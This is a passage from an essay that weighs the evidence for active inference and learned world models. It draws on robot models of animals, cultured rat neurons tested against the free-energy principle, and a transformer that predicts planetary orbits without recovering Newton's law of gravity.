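In one trial, Yokozawa and colleagues' wheeled robot started out facing a wall and turned to see more of the room, much as a lost person might. It turned because its score for each movement included information gain. The trial shows that information gain can produce this behaviour, but people may look around for some other reason, such as a habit of turning away from walls. Only evidence about people can show whether information gain drives their behaviour and whether active inference describes human minds.

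Most of the simulated robots that Tinker and colleagues trained learned exceptions to a rule, lost them and later recovered them, as children do with irregular verbs. Such a detailed match makes it easier to assume that the robots and children learn in the same way. But any learner that memorises single cases before it picks up the general pattern might go through the same phase, even if it doesn't minimise free energy.

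### How a behaviour could arise and how it does

Two systems can behave alike but work differently, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, applies it to robots built to test ideas about animals. Webb distinguishes the claim that a robot's mechanism could be like the animal's from the claim that it is, which needs stronger reasons.

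Webb's example of the desert ant shows how hard the second claim is to support. These ants use landmarks to find their way home. According to one hypothesis, an ant stores a snapshot of the view from home and compares it with what it sees now. Researchers built this mechanism into a robot and tested it in the Sahara, using black cylinders as landmarks, as in earlier experiments with ants. The robot got home. It also got home when they simplified the method so that it stored only the average direction of the landmarks. Since both mechanisms work, the robot's success cannot show which one the ant uses.

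A robot's failure can be more informative than its success. Lobsters track smells through water, and one hypothesis was that they compare the concentrations at their two antennules (small antennae) at a single moment. Researchers ruled this out by giving the rule to a robot, which failed when they tested it in the same flow tank used for the lobsters.

Robots can also show that a behaviour can come from a simpler mechanism than people thought. When people draw curves, their hand speed varies with the curvature of the path according to the two-thirds power law. In a study that Webb describes, people made repeated drawing movements, and a robot arm with seven joints then copied them using ordinary PID control. Like the people, the arm followed the law for small patterns and departed from it for large ones. The controller did not represent the law, so the brain need not represent it either.

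Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much a successful match is worth. The odds on a theory change by the factor

P(match | theory) / P(match | rivals)

If the theory gives the robot's behaviour a probability of 0.9 and its rivals give it 0.8, observing that behaviour raises a 50% confidence in the theory to only 53%. If the rivals give it 0.1, confidence rises to 90%. Nearly every account of exploration predicts that a lost agent will look around, so the wheeled robot's turn is closer to the first case.

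Webb counts a robot as a model of an animal only if it exists physically and its builders aim to address a hypothesis about a biological system. Most robots that run on active inference or world models don't meet this definition. Webb excludes industrial robot arms and most neural network controllers, which would exclude Fujii and Murata's arm. Taniguchi and colleagues do have biological ambitions. They want robots that develop as infants do, through their own physical and social interactions, instead of learning from labelled data.

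Some commentators asked for more than Webb did. *Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?*, a response from the same year, answers "No" and argues that every variable and mechanism in a model must have a counterpart in the animal. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* compares modelling an invented mechanism, when something is known about the real one, to working with the good hand tied behind one's back. Few robot studies of active inference would meet either standard, since their networks and motors do not correspond to particular parts of a body.

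### Almost any sensible behaviour fits

Theories that treat the mind as Bayesian have an additional problem. A theorist who can choose the prior freely will nearly always find one that fits the behavior. This follows from the complete class theorem in statistics, which is roughly that every admissible way of behaving is the best choice for an agent with some prior. A way of behaving is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

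Imagine watching someone decide whether to open the closed pot. Missing a ball costs them M, and opening an empty pot costs them C. After a glimpse o, a Bayesian would open the pot if

[p(o | ball) / p(o | no ball)] × [p(ball) / p(no ball)] × [M / C] > 1

The first factor comes from the evidence, the second from the person's prior and the third from their preferences. By changing the evidence, an experimenter can find the product of the other two factors, but not how much each contributes. With the earlier probabilities of a red patch (0.8 with a ball inside and 0.2 without), the first factor is 4 after red and a quarter otherwise. A person who thinks a ball is as likely as not, and minds both mistakes equally, opens the pot only after seeing red. So does a person who gives the ball a one in ten chance but minds missing it nine times as much as opening an empty pot. These two people would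 make the same choice after any glimpse, clear or faint.

A theorist can explain even foolish-looking behaviour as rational by assuming the right preferences. Someone who opens the pot only when they have seen no red patch does badly if they want the ball, because the opposite rule would serve them better whether or not the ball was there. The theorist can still treat them as rational by supposing that they would rather not find it.

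Researchers can read a robot's preferences and priors in its program, but they often infer an animal's from the same behaviour that those preferences and priors are meant to explain. To test the explanation properly, they have to measure the priors in some other way, or estimate them in one task and keep them fixed in the next.

### What a body adds

Rodney Brooks called the world its own best model because it is "always exactly up to date and complete in every detail" (quoted in *Dysphoria mundi*, a 2026 call for papers from the Bibliotheca Hertziana). Webb makes a related argument for testing hypotheses about animals on physical robots. A simulated environment includes only what the programmer already thought relevant, often in a form that suits the hypothesis, while real air, water and ground contain things that nobody thought to include.

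Robots modeled on crickets have shown that a body in the right surroundings can produce behavior that an observer might credit to an internal model. A female cricket finds a male by his song and ignores songs at the wrong pitch. An air tube connects her two ears, and this arrangement gives a good sense of direction only at the pitch of her own species' song. Researchers copied it in a robot and found that the ear alone could account for her ignoring other pitches, without her brain comparing each song with a stored pattern. In another robot, a circuit of four neurons was enough to "choose" between songs with different rhythms.

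Some philosophers give the body a larger role. Gallagher and Allen (2016), in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, contrast accounts of prediction that rely on Bayesian models inside the brain with "predictive engagement", which comes from enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. If enactivism is right, a simulation without a real body leaves out part of cognition as well as a source of practical difficulty.

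A physical robot may still be a crude model. Webb points out that a two-wheeled robot is a simpler model of movement than a simulated six-legged insect. One robot modelled a worm that follows chemicals, but the robot followed light instead. In the Sahara, the researchers found it hard to compare how precisely the robot and the ants got home, because the two differ in size and in how they move. Using a physical robot also does not solve underdetermination, since both landmark methods worked on one. The active inference controllers on the Panda arm coped with real loads and sensor noise, which makes them better engineering than a controller that works only in simulation, but those tests provide little evidence about whether the human arm works in the same way.

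### Neurons in a dish

The most direct test on living cells comes from Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of these. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the stimulating electrodes copied the first source with a probability of 75% and the second with 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons had to tell the sources apart, much as a listener separates two voices in a noisy room. Training took 100 sessions, each with the same 256-second sequence of pulses and about four minutes of rest.

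With training, neurons near some electrodes came to respond strongly when the first source was on and weakly when it was off, and neurons near other electrodes did the same for the second source. A drug that blocks one of the main mechanisms for changing connections between neurons partly prevented this change, which suggests that the neurons were learning.

To connect this learning with free energy, Isomura and colleagues modelled the neurons as a simple one-layer network. From the equation for the network's activity, they derived a cost function that the activity reduces. This function has the same mathematical form as variational free energy under a particular generative model. Under this correspondence, the neurons' firing represents a belief about the sources, the connection strengths represent what the network has learned about which source drives which electrode, and the firing threshold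 represents a prior.

They then tested the translation with drugs. One made the neurons more excitable, which corresponds to expecting the sources to be on, and another made them less excitable. In simulation, the network learned well with a prior of 0.5 and poorly with 0.2 or 0.8. In the dish, both drugs impaired learning. This is only modest support, because many accounts of neurons would predict that making them more or less excitable impairs learning.

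In the second, harder test, Isomura and colleagues used recordings from only the first ten sessions to predict the other ninety. The predicted connection strengths differed from the estimated ones by less than 4% up to the last session, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, calls this work the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform Bayesian inference.

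The prediction could have failed, because Isomura and colleagues derived the learning rule from the equation for activity, and the cells might have followed a different rule. But the derived rule is a form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together, plus a correction that keeps activity stable. A neuroscientist could propose the same rule and make the same predictions without mentioning free energy. Isomura and colleagues use the complete class theorem to justify describing as Bayesian any network whose activity and learning reduce a shared cost function. The main results compare the predictions with recordings, not with the predictions of a rival learning rule. The experiment therefore supports their model of the network but does not show that free energy describes it better than ordinary neuroscience does.

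The neurons also could not change what they sensed, because the sequence of pulses was fixed in advance. The experiment tested perception and learning but not preferences or expected free energy, which an active inference robot uses to plan.

### Predictions that rivals do not share

Much of the evidence from human studies fits several theories at once. A finding that expectations affect perception, for instance, supports the free energy principle as well as older ideas such as predictive coding and Bayesian inference. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, separates the principle's distinctive predictions from those it shares with these older ideas.

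*Prediction in action*, a review of active inference, compares it with rival accounts of planning, decision-making, motor control and adaptation to altered sensations. It lists predictions that only active inference makes, including that people act on optimistic beliefs about their upcoming actions, that they maximise information gain when their options are equally valuable, and that the brain has to dampen sensation early and unselectively before a movement can start. The review finds existing work broadly consistent with some of these predictions, but calls the support "fragmentary" because most studies were not designed to distinguish active inference from its competitors.

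Earlier reviews came to similar conclusions. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, reports that the evidence for predictive coding and active inference is mixed, citing a 2024 review by Hodson, Mehta and Smith among others. One problem is that researchers define the main concepts too loosely to refute several of the claims. Samara gives the example of anxiety. In one account, anxious people hold too firmly to the belief that their body is in danger. In another, their brains give too little weight to signals such as the heartbeat. Both accounts use the same vocabulary, and either could explain why anxious people perform differently on a test of sensing their own heartbeat. An experimenter could tell them apart by independently changing what people expect and how clear the signal is. The first account predicts a larger effect from expectations, and the second from clarity.

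Samara describes two brain-scanning experiments in which listeners could form expectations from repeated sounds and from instructions about the task. Responses from the midbrain to the cortex reflected both sources, though they could have reflected only one. This is good evidence that the brain combines the two kinds of expectation in hearing, but it doesn't show whether people choose actions by expected free energy.

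A test of that claim could use the prediction about equally valuable options. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two pots. Each pays a coin half the time, and both take the same effort to open. The left pot also shows the colour of a ball, which a computer has drawn from N equally likely colours and which never affects the pay. Opening the left pot gains ln N nats of information about the ball, and opening the right pot gains none. If people choose with probability proportional to exp(−dG), where d is a precision, and have no preference among colours, the pay cancels out and they pick the left pot with probability

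N^d / (N^d + 1)

The table compares this prediction, for d = 1, with those of two rival models. In the first, people care only about pay. In the second, they also get a bonus for learning anything new, with its size fixed here to match active inference at two colours.

| Chance of choosing the left pot | 1 colour | 2 colours | 4 colours | 8 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
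| Pay only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pay plus a fixed bonus for news | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Choosing d after seeing the data could make the first row steeper or flatter. The theory also uses d to explain how randomly people choose in general, so the researchers could estimate it from a separate task and predict the whole row in advance. A perfect match would show that people value information by the amount active inference predicts, even when they cannot use it, which most existing studies were not designed to show. It would not distinguish active inference from a reinforcement learning model whose bonus equals the information gain.

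In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel that a fake hand is their own when they see it stroked while their real hand, hidden from view, is stroked too. When what they see and what they feel conflict in this way, people also make small movements without being aware of them. Maselli, Lanillos and Pezzulo (2022), in *Active inference unifies intentional and conflict-resolution imperatives of motor control*, explain these movements as attempts to bring the seen and felt positions together. A theory in which people move only to achieve goals in the world would not predict them.

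Some rivals to active inference also rely on prediction. In active inference, someone reaching for a cup first predicts the sensations of reaching, and the movement then removes the prediction error. *Action Prevents Error* proposes that movement prevents the error from arising. Both accounts predict the same reach, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to look for the error signal in the nervous system at the moment the movement starts.

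Advocates see the connection with experiments more favourably. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, argue that the history of predictive coding brings theory and experiment into close contact, because it generates hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. The theory has produced many hypotheses, but the reviews object that too few of the experiments could have favoured a rival theory.

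### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

People often make a similar inference about learned world models, assuming that a network that predicts the world accurately must have learned how it works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler described the orbits precisely in the seventeenth century but could not explain them. Newton later derived them from laws of motion and gravity, which also solved problems that Kepler's description did not cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would behave as if it knew Newton's laws.

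They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small sample of a new quantity, the gravitational force on a planet, and looked at how it filled in the rest. Newton's law is

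F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed only a few examples. But after seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others badly.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems, using a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's answers for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws of gravity, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they used a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

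The data may explain part of the failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network given only positions has little chance of learning that mass. But orbits do show how gravity weakens with distance, and three of the five formulas omit distance.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. It had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost other facts about the board. Networks that came closer to using the true board also did better at new tasks, such as judging which colour had more pieces. This matters for robots because a major attraction of a world model is that engineers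 can reuse it for new goals.

The result does not show that neural networks cannot learn physical laws. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a study of how built-in assumptions guide what transformers learn, notes that the reason for the original failure remained unclear. People can also predict motion without knowing Newton's laws, as children do when they catch a ball and astronomers did when they predicted the positions of planets long before Newton. The network's failure is therefore a poor reason to call it less like a mind, though it is a good reason not to infer from accurate predictions that a network or an animal understands causes.

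### Having a world model and understanding the world

A network that passed the gravity test might still not understand gravity. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that an AI system can track the states of things and predict the consequences of changes without understanding them as people do. One of their examples from the philosophy of science is a mathematical proof. A person can check that each line follows from the one before and still not know why the theorem is true. In their view, a world model accounts for checking the proof but not for understanding it.

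The AAAI conference accepted their paper, and the reviews are on Gupta's website. One reviewer asked whether a network that had learned to predict falling apples might have learned gravity in the form of millions of weights instead of a readable formula. The orbit experiment suggests a way to find out. It tested whether the network could learn about forces quickly, as a system that had learned gravity in any form should. The same reviewer pointed out that Gemini Deep Think, a Google model, had solved five problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes more than checking proofs. That is a reason to think that some AI systems go beyond verification, but it does not show that a world model lets them do so.

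Another reviewer found the argument circular, since Gupta and Pruthi define world models narrowly and then show that narrow models miss something. The reviewer asked why a world model couldn't include a concept such as "prime number". Gupta and Pruthi answered that if researchers may add any concept they like, they can redescribe any phenomenon as a world model, and nothing could count against the idea. The complete class theorem raises the same worry about priors and preferences. But because Gupta and Pruthi keep their narrow definition, researchers who use a broader one can reply that the criticism does not apply to them.

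Gupta and Pruthi also decline to define understanding, because philosophers have not agreed on a definition and choosing one would create false precision. Without a definition, there is no test that a machine could pass or fail. Their cases are more convincing as a warning against treating a world model as proof of understanding than as an argument that machines cannot understand. Gupta and Pruthi accept that AI systems might come to understand in some other way.

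A theme issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A*, published in May 2026, takes the broader approach. Its editors, Safron, Levin and Klimaj, don't settle on one definition of a world model, and the collection covers causal, collective and narrative forms of world modelling, among others. They describe a recurring question about whether AI systems trained on vast amounts of data learn the features that mark the world models of living things, or whether their abilities come mainly from surface statistical regularities in the data. The world models of living things depend on context, unfold in time and reflect what matters to the organism.

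Active inference partly addresses this, because its agents' models include preferences. But evolution has shaped what an animal seeks, and an animal that fails to find food dies, whereas Fujii and Murata's arm is no worse off if the ball ends up on the table.
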